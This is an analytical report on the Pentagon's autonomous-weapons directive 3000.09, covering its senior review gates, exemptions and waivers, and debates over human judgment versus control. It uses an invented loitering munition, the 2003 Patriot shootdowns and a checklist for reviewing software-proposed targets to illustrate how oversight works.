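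Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the proposal, argue that this follows the directive's logic. The existing definition depends on what a person still has to do, so it should not matter whether the decision happens inside a drone or on a server. They also appeal to the White House memorandum, which treats AI as a stack of technologies and requires that people can monitor and correct AI systems. Their main evidence comes from Ukraine, which has around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. One small attack drone can need three to six people, which creates strong pressure to let software assign the targets. An inspector who examined only the drones would then miss the software that chose whom to attack.

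This is a good reason to examine the software, but the proposed definition would still exclude a recommender that needs a person's approval, because it cannot engage anything without further human intervention. The definition would mainly cover software that launches attacks by itself, which the present directive already covers once the software has a weapon to launch. The directive also defines an operator as a person, so a drone that takes its targets from a program does not count as semi-autonomous. The proposal would still help prevent a contractor from arguing that the software and the drones are separate products.

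Bondar and Mande also describe the scope more broadly, as any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would include recommenders and much else. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, supply chains and budget data. A program that sends fuel to a bomber squadron contributes to destruction, but no one would want three top officials to review it. Even if the rule covered only targeting functions, it would be hard to require fresh approval after every substantial change to an algorithm when users keep extending the software. The officials would probably approve large batches of updates that they had no time to understand.

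Bondar and Mande want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now and to evaluate systematically how the software fails. They warn that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", and CSIS does not propose the wider definition mainly to slow anything down. A new directive could easily adopt their definition but weaken the review, putting more systems through a process that achieved less.

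Noah Tan's more modest proposal, published in Just Security, would keep the present categories and make them more precise. Tan asks how tightly bound a specific target group has to be. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and how far the commander who approved the original target is responsible if the drones attack unlawfully.

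Tan seems to overstate the uncertainty when he infers from the word "particular" that a category like "any armored vehicle" might be too broad, because the directive expressly rules out general classes. The scattered formation is still a real problem. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators selected target groups at Russian airfields, and the drones could continue after losing their signal. That case was easier because parked aircraft, unlike tanks, are likely to still be there when the drone arrives.

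The directive's design rules provide part of an answer. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended must break it off or get more input from an operator. A swarm that can no longer identify the tanks the commander selected should arguably do the same. If its designers intend it to search for any similar tank nearby instead, it is selecting targets by type and should count as autonomous. The update could say this in two sentences, and could require operators to confirm a moving group again after a set time. These additions would help programme offices and take little effort to make.

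Tan's proposal is much less specific about software. He notes that the company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and he asks the Pentagon to clarify where such systems belong. The request is fair, but the Pentagon could satisfy it by clearly stating that these systems are outside the directive, which would leave them without senior review.

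Congress has considered a third approach, which does not require defining a weapon. In June 2026, members of the House Armed Services Committee moved to require governance of AI that the military uses for targeting and planning. Clark, an expert at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that, after the use of such systems in the war with Iran, this would mean "some kind of governance around those too". This seems the most promising approach to recommenders, because the rules could require test results, operator training and a named official without having the Pentagon's most senior officials review every update. Much would depend on how specific the rules are, since a department can satisfy a vague duty to have "governance" by writing a policy that nobody has to follow.

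## Taking an autonomous weapon through senior review

A loitering munition that searches for a type of tank is not exempt, so three senior officials have to approve it before formal development and three again before fielding.

### Who approves, and when

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces, take part in both approvals. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The change makes sense because the first decision is mostly about whether a design is sound, while the second is about a finished product that somebody has to buy and maintain.

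All three reviewers must approve the system. In the Department of Defense's flow chart, a review that does not end in approval leads to the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." The directive provides no appeal and sets no deadline for a decision.

The military service or agency that wants the weapon sends its request to the under secretary for policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The weapon still needs all the ordinary procurement approvals.

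Formal development starts only at Milestone B or after the preliminary design review, so a programme may have built and flown prototypes by then. Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office in 2023, told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. This is reasonable because the officials need a design to examine, but by then many people may have a stake in its approval.

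A weapon that a company has developed at its own expense may skip the first review. The directive requires both reviews if a weapon is "to be developed and then fielded by DoD", so a finished product seems to need only the second. The officials would then not see the weapon until its design was expensive to change.

The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group does much of the preparation. Its members represent the three under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational test and evaluation, and four parts of the Joint Staff, including the chairman's legal counsel. Members must be government employees or active-duty service members, which excludes contractors. The group supports the approvers during a review but has no vote. If a service asks, it also advises beforehand on whether a weapon needs review and what problems are likely to come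 up. A programme office should probably ask before the weapon is built, while it can still fix problems in the design.

### The conditions at the two gates

The approvers have to verify seven conditions at each gate. The two lists do not match exactly, so the table has nine rows.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its displays, doctrine and training allow such judgment, and careful, lawful use |
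| Time, area and other limits | The design keeps engagements within the limits that commanders and operators intend, or else ends them or asks for more input | No separate condition |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for them | No separate condition |
| Safety and security | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | The safety and security measures are in place, and somebody monitors changes in environment, data and use |
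| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Training and doctrine | No separate condition | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand the weapon's limits |
| Displays and controls | No separate condition | Trained operators can readily understand them, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off |
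| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist for following the department's AI principles and strategy | The deployment and use of the AI will follow them |
| Legal review | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the review |

At the first gate, a programme can satisfy most of the conditions with a design or a plan, but at the second it needs results. For example, a plan to test the weapon against jamming is enough to enter formal development, but the programme must run the tests before fielding. The condition on AI is an exception, because a programme can still meet it partly with a commitment at the second gate.

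The second list drops two subjects, the weapon's limits of time and area and the risks to non-targets. The directive's general policy partly makes up for the first omission, since testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon stays within those limits. The second omission is more worrying. Testing has to be rigorous enough for the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, and the legal review has to consider civilians, but no condition directly requires proof that the design's safeguards protect them. A careful programme would report how often the weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for targets, even if reviewers did not ask for it.

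None of the conditions sets a numerical limit. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. This is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but it leaves the officials to decide what is acceptable, and they do not have to publish their decision.

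### An invented munition at the first gate

The directive does not prescribe a set of documents, so the evidence files below are one practical interpretation of its conditions. The Dunlin munition and its figures are invented.

The US Army wants the Dunlin to search a square of open country, ten kilometres on each side, for one model of enemy tank. It can search for up to 40 minutes and dives on the first such tank it recognises. The crew can call it off as long as the radio link works. If it finds nothing, it disarms itself and lands.

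The programme office first sends the working group a short description of the Dunlin's modes, targets and limits. The group advises that the weapon needs senior review and warns that the approvers will ask about jamming, which could stop the crew from calling off an attack. The office keeps this advice as the first item in its file.

It then prepares seven documents, one for each condition:

1. A concept of employment, which states who may order a launch and how recent their surveillance of the area must be.
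2. A description of how the software keeps the Dunlin within its square and its 40 minutes, and what happens if it loses satellite navigation.
3. A list of things it could mistake for the tank, such as tractors, or captured tanks that friendly troops are driving, with a measure against each.
4. A hazard analysis that covers malfunctions, tampering and cyberattacks.
5. A test plan with decoys, jamming and bad weather, and with pass marks that the office sets before the tests.
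6. A plan for following the department's AI principles, including records of where the training images came from.
7. A preliminary legal review, which the Army's lawyers coordinate with the Pentagon's general counsel.

The officials approve formal development. Everyone will need to know exactly what they approved when the weapon changes, so the office should make sure the written approval specifies it: this model of tank, in open country, for 40 minutes, against the kinds of jamming and decoys in the test plan.

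### The same munition at the second gate

Three years later, the office returns with a test report showing that the Dunlin dived at a tractor 3 times in 400 passes. The engineers then changed the software to require a closer match before attacking. In a second round of tests, the Dunlin made no such errors but missed more tanks. The file contains both rounds because the officials have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a report with only the better round would make the weapon look more predictable than it is.

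The file also needs evidence of how well crews exercise judgment. The Army has run exercises in which crews should have refused some launches, for instance because the surveillance was two hours old, and recorded how many crews did. The results are better evidence than a certificate showing that everyone attended the course. The exercises do not count as fielding, so the Army could hold them before the second approval.

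To show that it can correct the weapon, the office gave its engineers pictures of an unfamiliar decoy and timed them. They retrained, tested and reloaded the software in four days. The rest of the file contains the security test results, the operators' manual, a plan for monitoring the weapon in service, an account of how its use will follow the AI principles, and the final legal review. The lawyers have to review the version that passed the tests because the engineers changed the software after the preliminary review.

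With this approval, the Army can issue the Dunlin to units for operations.

### Changes that reopen the approval

A year later, a division asks for a Dunlin that can also attack military fuel trucks. This version needs another senior review, even though the airframe stays the same and the engineers only need to train the software on new images.

A weapon can fall outside its approval when its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change. Adding fuel trucks changes both the targets and the algorithm. It also greatly increases the risk to civilians, because a military fuel truck can look much like a civilian one. The new version therefore has to pass both gates, but units can keep using the old version against tanks.

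The office can reuse the parts of its file that have not changed. At the first gate, it adds a comparison of the new version with the approved scope, a new list of likely mistakes, a test plan for trucks, a revised concept of employment and a new preliminary legal review. At the second gate, it adds the test results, revised training and a final legal review. It should also repeat the old tests on tanks, in case the retraining made the software worse at recognising them.

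The timing of the first gate is not obvious for a change like this, because retraining may take a few weeks and involve neither a Milestone B nor a preliminary design review. The office would do well to agree on a date with the working group in writing before the engineers start.

A smaller change, such as an update that recognises the same tank slightly faster, would need testing but probably not senior review. The list of changes applies only to modified weapons. If the enemy starts welding cages onto its tanks and nobody alters the Dunlin, the directive does not expressly require the three officials to review it again, even though the countermeasures have changed. The Army then has to detect the problem through the monitoring plan and act on it.

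### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-in-command, can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four approving officials can request a waiver. If a war began while the Dunlin was still in testing, the deputy secretary could let the Army use it without the second approval.

The Department of Defense's 2012 text did not allow a waiver to remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 text has no such exception, but the practical effect is limited because the waiver covers only the section on senior review and the paragraph that requires the approvals. The services still have separate duties to conduct legal reviews, test their weapons and design them for human judgment. A waiver removes the requirement that someone outside the programme's own service verify all this before anyone uses the weapon.

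The directive does not define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of a waiver within 30 days and give its reasons and expected duration.

### How often the Pentagon has used the review

The Pentagon has not published the number of reviews, refusals or waivers. Its last clear statement was in March 2019, when a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed senior review. This could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or that programme offices had designed or classified their weapons to avoid it.

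Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 reissue. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons over several months of questions and did not explain why. In August 2023, one senior expert in the department said "We have started that process", but added that the details were "not unclassified". This suggests that at least one weapon had entered review by then, but does not show whether any had passed.

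The Pentagon was also buying many more drones. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had signed the new directive, launched the Replicator initiative to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She said these systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, so the number of drones is weak evidence of how many reviews took place.

Later statements point to few approvals, or none. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. In June a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in the report carried by NDTV, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Taken literally, this means that no AI weapon like the Dunlin was in use, though one might have passed the first gate. Just Security wrote in July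 that it knew of no reports that the US military had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, but that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, might eventually produce one.

More weapons may need review soon. The unpublished targeting doctrine that Bloomberg saw says the speed of future warfare and rivals' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

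### Too slow, too permissive or misunderstood

Complaints that senior review is too slow mostly draw on arguments about other approvals. The White House memorandum of June 2026 blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that held back military AI, but it doesn't mention senior review. According to ExecutiveGov, the defense secretary's September memo on counter-drone equipment tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. It also says lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and it allows interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. None of this applies to the Dunlin, but it suggests how the department's leaders might want to change senior review.

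There is no public evidence that the review has delayed a particular weapon. But the directive could easily cause delays, because it requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly before it is fielded, yet requires two more rounds of approval for a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms. If an enemy changed its decoys every month, the Dunlin's engineers could update the software in four days but might then have to wait for the under secretaries to approve it. The directive does not prevent the officials from avoiding much of this delay by approving a range of updates in advance, such as new images of the same tank, as long as the software still passes a fixed set of tests.

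Human Rights Watch makes the opposite complaint, calling the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns these weapons raise. It accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies for them. But because the directive does not prohibit any weapon outright, one that attacks people can go through the same review as the Dunlin, and the same officials can approve it. A better test report will not satisfy someone who believes that no machine should ever select a person to attack.

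CSIS thought people mainly misunderstood the directive. The 2022 article that corrected two officers about the "human in the loop" also called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". That praise can only have referred to the written procedure, because no weapon had yet needed the review, according to the latest public information. The conditions are demanding, but how strictly officials apply them is unknown, and that would matter a great deal to both groups of critics.

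### From the 2012 directive to the order for a new one

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012. Changes in May 2017 only updated titles and references. Hicks signed the current version on 25 January 2023. Horowitz said the department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and attributed the release to "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy."

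He also called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". That is fair for the directive as a whole but undersells the changes to senior review:

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers | The same three at both gates: the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The vice chairman replaces the chairman, and the third approver differs between the gates |
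| Conditions | Five before formal development, six before fielding | Seven at each gate |
| Risks to non-targets | No separate condition | A condition at the first gate |
| Monitoring and quick reprogramming | Not among the conditions | Both required before fielding |
| Changes that reopen approval | No list | Five kinds of change |
| Working group | None | Advises services and supports the approvers |
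| Waiver | Cannot lift the legal review | No such exception |

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which the president issued on 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a yearly review. No update had been published by early December. The Pentagon must tell the defense committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so the committees may know of a revision that is not public. The memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

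NSPM-11 does not specify what should happen to the two gates, the exemptions or the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and follow the memorandum's general policies. One policy is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer approvals or wider exemptions. Another requires AI systems to be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If applied strictly to weapons, this requirement could rule out a Dunlin that keeps searching for targets after it loses its radio link, which the 2023 directive allows if the weapon stays within its limits. The update could therefore be stricter than the present text in some places and looser in others.

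Yearly reviews are also a problem for programmes that take several years. The Dunlin, for example, could pass the first gate under one version of the directive and reach the second under another. The update should state whether earlier approvals remain valid. Until the update appears, a programme office should ask the working group whether changes are coming before it settles a design.

Congress may write part of the review procedure into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included the existing review process in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The language largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. If this becomes law, the Pentagon could no longer abolish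 the review by rewriting its own directive. The draft would also require systems to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an engagement. Depending on the final wording, that requirement could be a problem for any weapon designed to work under jamming. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain after the Democrats' midterm victories.

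The Pentagon is planning a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that a memo published on 3 December sets out steps to establish it by next October, and that the department wants Congress to let the command buy equipment much as a military service does. The 2023 directive's approval requirement would apply to the command's weapons, as it does throughout the department. But the bodies that must submit weapons for review are the military departments, Special Operations Command, and the defence agencies and field activities. If the new command is going to develop weapons, the update should add it to that list.

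## Designing and using a weapon so that people exercise judgment

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon the Pentagon develops must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", whether or not the weapon goes through senior review. Directive 3000.09 does not define the phrase. The main official explanation is *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the UN talks. It discusses the 2012 version of the directive, but the 2023 version kept the phrase.

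### Judgment before the launch

According to the paper, the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and sometimes it is low. The Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun, hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so making a sailor aim each shot would endanger the crew for little benefit.

The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who controls every part of a weapon but approves recommended strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment". Automation can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the situation.

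If nobody approves each shot, people have to exercise most of their judgment before the launch. A commander considering the Dunlin, the invented munition that searches for one model of tank, decides whether to use it when a missile aimed at one particular tank might be enough. The commander also decides which type of target it may attack, and where and for how long it searches. Rules of engagement, the orders governing when and against whom a military may use force, might forbid launches near a village. After the launch, the crew can still call off an attack if the radio link works.

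The United States gives two examples of such limits. If a weapon stays inside an enemy headquarters complex, using it is much like shelling the complex with artillery, because the whole area is a lawful target. A weapon can also search for a signal that civilian objects generally don't emit, such as that of an enemy radar. In both cases the commander, rather than the machine, makes the legal assessment. But that assessment depends on the commander's information, and the weapon won't detect that a field hospital has moved into the complex.

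One use of autonomous functions listed in a later commentary, United States (2020), is attacking specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. The Dunlin's commander also activates it without knowing of a specific target, and may not even know whether there is a tank in the area.

### The case for "meaningful human control"

Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani report in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that more than 70 states at the UN talks in March supported a firmer, binding rule on human control, or on judgment and control together. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

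Spoljaric (2024), president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes the best argument for control in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*. She asks how a user can determine that an attack will not cause excessive civilian harm without knowing exactly what, where or when the weapon will strike. Proportionality depends on the facts of a particular attack, and the Dunlin's commander may not have them.

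The United States answers that limits can make the possible results predictable enough. An artillery officer who shells a headquarters doesn't know who is in which room either. This argument is convincing for a small area that the commander has under surveillance, but less so for a large area over a long period.

Spoljaric's question is therefore a strong argument for tight limits, which the ICRC also wants. Daily Times' *UN, Red Cross call for restrictions on 'killer robots'* reports that in 2023 she and the UN secretary-general called for limits on where, when and for how long forces use autonomous weapons, on the types of target and on the scale of force, as well as effective supervision and timely deactivation. The Dunlin's commander already makes most of these choices. The ICRC wants a treaty to require such limits, whereas the directive leaves their extent to designers and commanders.

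The best argument for the American standard is that an operator who approves strikes by reflex would satisfy a rule that required only control. Campaigners can reply that they add "meaningful" for this reason. Human Rights Watch (2018) explains that states use such qualifiers to emphasise that control should not be illusory. Control also does not have to mean personally firing the weapon. When Human Rights Watch (2026) defended the UN draft's paragraph on control and judgment, it listed oversight by a "responsible chain of command" among the components.

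The United States also objects, correctly, that people interpret "human control" in different ways, but "appropriate" is at least as vague and sets no minimum. The Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons, and an outsider could hardly prove it wrong. Mako and Al-Thani see advantages in this flexibility, but warn that the standard could become "more formal than substantive" without minimum review procedures, more explainable systems and stricter control of high-risk functions. They also write that people must be able to intervene and override a weapon when necessary, which makes the directive sound stricter than it is, because it also permits weapons that nobody can call back.

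Better wording cannot resolve the moral disagreement. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser quoted in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), said that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". The US paper argues that using a technology that better protects civilians is likely to be more ethical than not using it. Evidence that machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers would strengthen the US argument but would not answer Hinds's objection, which is one reason the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

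The UN expert group's final text refers to "control and human judgment", and the United States did not block it. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that these words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. At the November conference, the United States proposed five years of discussion on nonbinding guidelines, according to KPBS. The proposal is consistent with its 2018 argument that technology would soon make any codified standard obsolete.

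### How much limits on time and area help

Some invented figures show what a commander's choices can achieve. Suppose a munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its sensor covers a strip one kilometre wide. In 30 minutes it searches 50 square kilometres. If each square kilometre contains two civilian vehicles that resemble the target, it passes 100 of them. With a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly engaging each one, the expected number of wrong engagements is:

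100 km/h × 1 km × 0.5 h × 2 per km² × 0.001 = 0.1

That is about one wrong attack for every ten flights. The commander could reduce the risk by shortening the search or choosing an emptier area:

| Search | Area covered | Civilian lookalikes | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, 2 lookalikes per km² | 50 km² | 100 | 0.1 |
| 5 minutes, 2 lookalikes per km² | 8.3 km² | About 17 | 0.017 |
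| 30 minutes, 0.1 lookalikes per km² | 50 km² | 5 | 0.005 |

The five-minute limit mainly helps a commander who knows roughly where the tanks are, because six short flights over different ground would carry the same total risk as one long flight. In this example, moving the search to emptier country helps more than cutting it to five minutes.

A short search also leaves less time for the facts to change, an advantage the formula leaves out. The United States notes that even an attack on an authorised target can be an unintended engagement if, for example, the two sides agree a ceasefire between the authorisation and the strike.

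The calculation assumes that the munition never searches the same ground twice, that the lookalikes are spread evenly, and that the error rate is the same at noon and at dusk. It also treats each mistake as independent, but in reality mistakes cluster. If the software confuses one model of grain truck with the tank, the risk of error for each truck in a convoy of that model could be far above 0.1 percent. A munition that destroys itself in its first attack can make only one such mistake, but fifty munitions with the same software could each make it.

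The error rate matters as much as the area. At the 0.75 percent error rate from the Dunlin's first round of tests, the 30-minute search would result in an expected 0.75 wrong engagements.

A commander can't tell from these figures alone whether an attack would be lawful. To judge proportionality, the commander would also need to know the number of people in or near each vehicle, the crew's chance of stopping an attack, and the military value of the tanks. But the commander can use the calculation to see which limit is worth tightening.

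### What the weapon has to do and show

The directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or ask for input when it cannot keep within its limits. The 2012 wording, as the US paper quotes it, mentioned only limits on time. The Department of Defense added limits on area in 2023, which was an improvement because a weapon can do a great deal of harm in the wrong place within its allotted time.

A time limit is easy to build because it needs little more than a clock. An area limit depends on navigation. If jamming prevents the Dunlin from fixing its position, it can no longer determine whether it is inside its square. It could request input from the crew, but the same jamming may have cut the radio link. Designers should therefore make the Dunlin end the engagement by default, with a request for input as an additional option when the link works.

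The directive also has three requirements for displays and controls, one of which is that trained operators must readily understand them. It suggests showing clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. "Attacking in 12 seconds unless stopped" is a much better message than "target found", which leaves the crew unsure whether the munition is waiting for permission or about to dive.

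The display must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. For the Dunlin, this should include the time left, its distance from the boundary, and the age of the last picture. A frozen picture that looks live could be worse than a blank screen, because the crew would keep trusting it.

Finally, operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and a programme office should time how long operators take to carry them out. If a munition takes six seconds to dive and a tired soldier takes ten to find and press the right control, the crew cannot effectively supervise it.

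Good design lets people exercise judgment but does not ensure that they will. The directive separately requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. A commander who launches a well-designed Dunlin without checking the latest surveillance could still breach that duty.

The services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review training and doctrine periodically, so that operators and commanders understand how the weapon behaves in realistic conditions, including enemy action. The certification requirement covers only operators, which is odd for a weapon like the Dunlin, whose commander makes most of the important decisions. A service could fix this by certifying commanders too.

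In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) asks the Pentagon to pay more attention to the use of these weapons. Deveraux proposes rules on certification, authority, restriction and accountability.

Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, goes into more detail on training. It would make operators prove regularly that they can identify targets and assess threats manually. They would train under jamming, retrain after software updates, and have a way to report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. The training rules are the best part of the bill. Its design rules, such as requiring the ability to intervene, apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and several apply only "when appropriate given system design", so a programme office could argue that intervention was never appropriate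 for its design.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, an American air defence system, shows how supervision can fail. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the system again mistook an aircraft for a missile.

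Soldiers were supervising the system in both cases. A British military inquiry found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them well for false alarms. The jet's friend-or-foe signal was probably not working. The crew believed that a missile was coming at them and saw little on the screen to make them doubt it.

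The United States concludes that such failures often result from operator error, and that better training and adherence to established procedures could prevent them. Training clearly mattered, but the classification rules and the display were also part of the problem, because a crew with a minute to decide depends heavily on the system's classification. The 2023 directive reflects this better by including "faulty human-machine interaction" as well as human error in its definition of failure.

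The same US paper cites Patriot as a weapon for which less human involvement may be appropriate, because machines react so quickly to incoming missiles. This is consistent with its lesson about the shootdowns. Speed is valuable when the object is a missile, but in 2003 the sky over Iraq contained far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. As with the civilian vehicles in the search example, even a low error rate can kill people when a weapon encounters many things it should not attack.

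A supervised system like Patriot can qualify for the directive's exemption for local defence, so its operators may be relying on a weapon that never went through senior review. Human judgment in using such a weapon then depends entirely on the ordinary requirements for displays, testing and training.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks the armed forces already have a good way to govern autonomous weapons. Writing for Blaze Media in 2026, he proposes using weapons control statuses, the orders that tell air defence crews how freely they may fire:

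| Status | What the unit may engage |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or under a specific order |
| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | Any target not positively identified as friendly |

A commander would choose the status according to how hard it is to tell targets from civilians. Thibeau would allow "tight" or "free" against warships in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, where he expects little civilian traffic, but would require "hold" in central Tehran. He wants doctrine to reserve the most permissive statuses for places where this distinction is easy to make. That would give "appropriate" some of the minimum content it lacks. Commanders already know the terms, and a named person sets each status, which makes it easier to hold someone responsible.

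In the search example, however, the statuses set no time limit or boundary, so the commander would still have to order both. "Tight" also depends on what counts as positive identification. A human crew learns this in training, but for a munition an engineer has to set a threshold in the software. That threshold may matter more than the status.

"Free" is worse, because a munition that applied the definition literally could attack a civilian truck that had not been positively identified as friendly. Human crews under "weapons free" must still obey the law of war and can recognise that they must not shoot down an airliner, but a machine would need that restriction in its programming.

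Even "hold" is less safe than Thibeau suggests. He describes it as requiring a human to authorise each engagement, but his definition also allows self-defence. The Patriot crew thought they were defending themselves when they fired at the Tornado, so "hold" would not necessarily have stopped them. If the Pentagon adopted the statuses for autonomous weapons, it would have to specify whether an uncrewed weapon may fire in its own defence without human authorisation.

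Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger officer, is more sceptical of autonomy. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners both reported movement. He authorised them to shoot, but they fired on the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

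This case is a strange one to use against machines, because a person made the mistake with good information and excellent troops. Ramos acknowledges that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he objects to letting it make the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from behaviour and context. Ramos argues that software only matches patterns and that more data will not fix this.

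He is probably too confident that AI can never do it, since a story about one human error can't prove a permanent limit on machines. But a commander has to decide about the weapon that exists now, and has no good reason to let it choose whom to shoot in streets full of civilians without strong test results from such streets.

Ramos and Thibeau agree more than their arguments suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, and Thibeau wants a person to authorise each attack in a crowded city. The directive allows this distinction between settings but does not require it. The Pentagon could add a rule that, in close combat among civilians, "appropriate" judgment means a person approves each engagement.

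## Reviewing targets proposed by software

Requiring a person to approve each attack achieves little if that person has neither the time nor the evidence to reject the software's proposals. This is a particular problem with software that recommends targets, because the Pentagon's senior review does not normally cover it. The officers who check its proposals are therefore often the main safeguard.

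### The checks, in order

A target proposed by software has to pass the same checks as one proposed by an analyst. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and national procedures set out the detailed steps. The latest American targeting doctrine is not public, so the middle column relies on the law of war and older published US procedure. The right-hand column lists steps a careful unit would add.

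| Check | What law or US procedure requires | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of the data | Analysts vet the intelligence behind the target | An expiry date, after which nobody can approve the target until an analyst looks again |
| Identity | Positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty about what the object is | An analyst describes the object before seeing the software's label |
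| Legal status | A judgment that it is a military objective, and a check against the no-strike list of protected sites | A written note of the likeliest civilian explanation |
| Expected civilian harm | A collateral damage estimate and a judgment about proportionality | Review by a specialist in civilian harm |
| Independence of corroboration | No fixed number of sources | Tracing each source back to the original sensor or informant |
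| Authority to approve | Approval by a commander with authority over that kind of target and that level of expected harm | Enough time to examine the evidence, and freedom to refuse |

The order of the checks matters because each one depends on those before it. The relevant age is that of the original observation, since a map updated this morning can display a classification somebody made ten years ago. The acceptable age depends on the target. A day-old sighting of a tank is nearly useless, while a year-old image of a bridge is usually fine.

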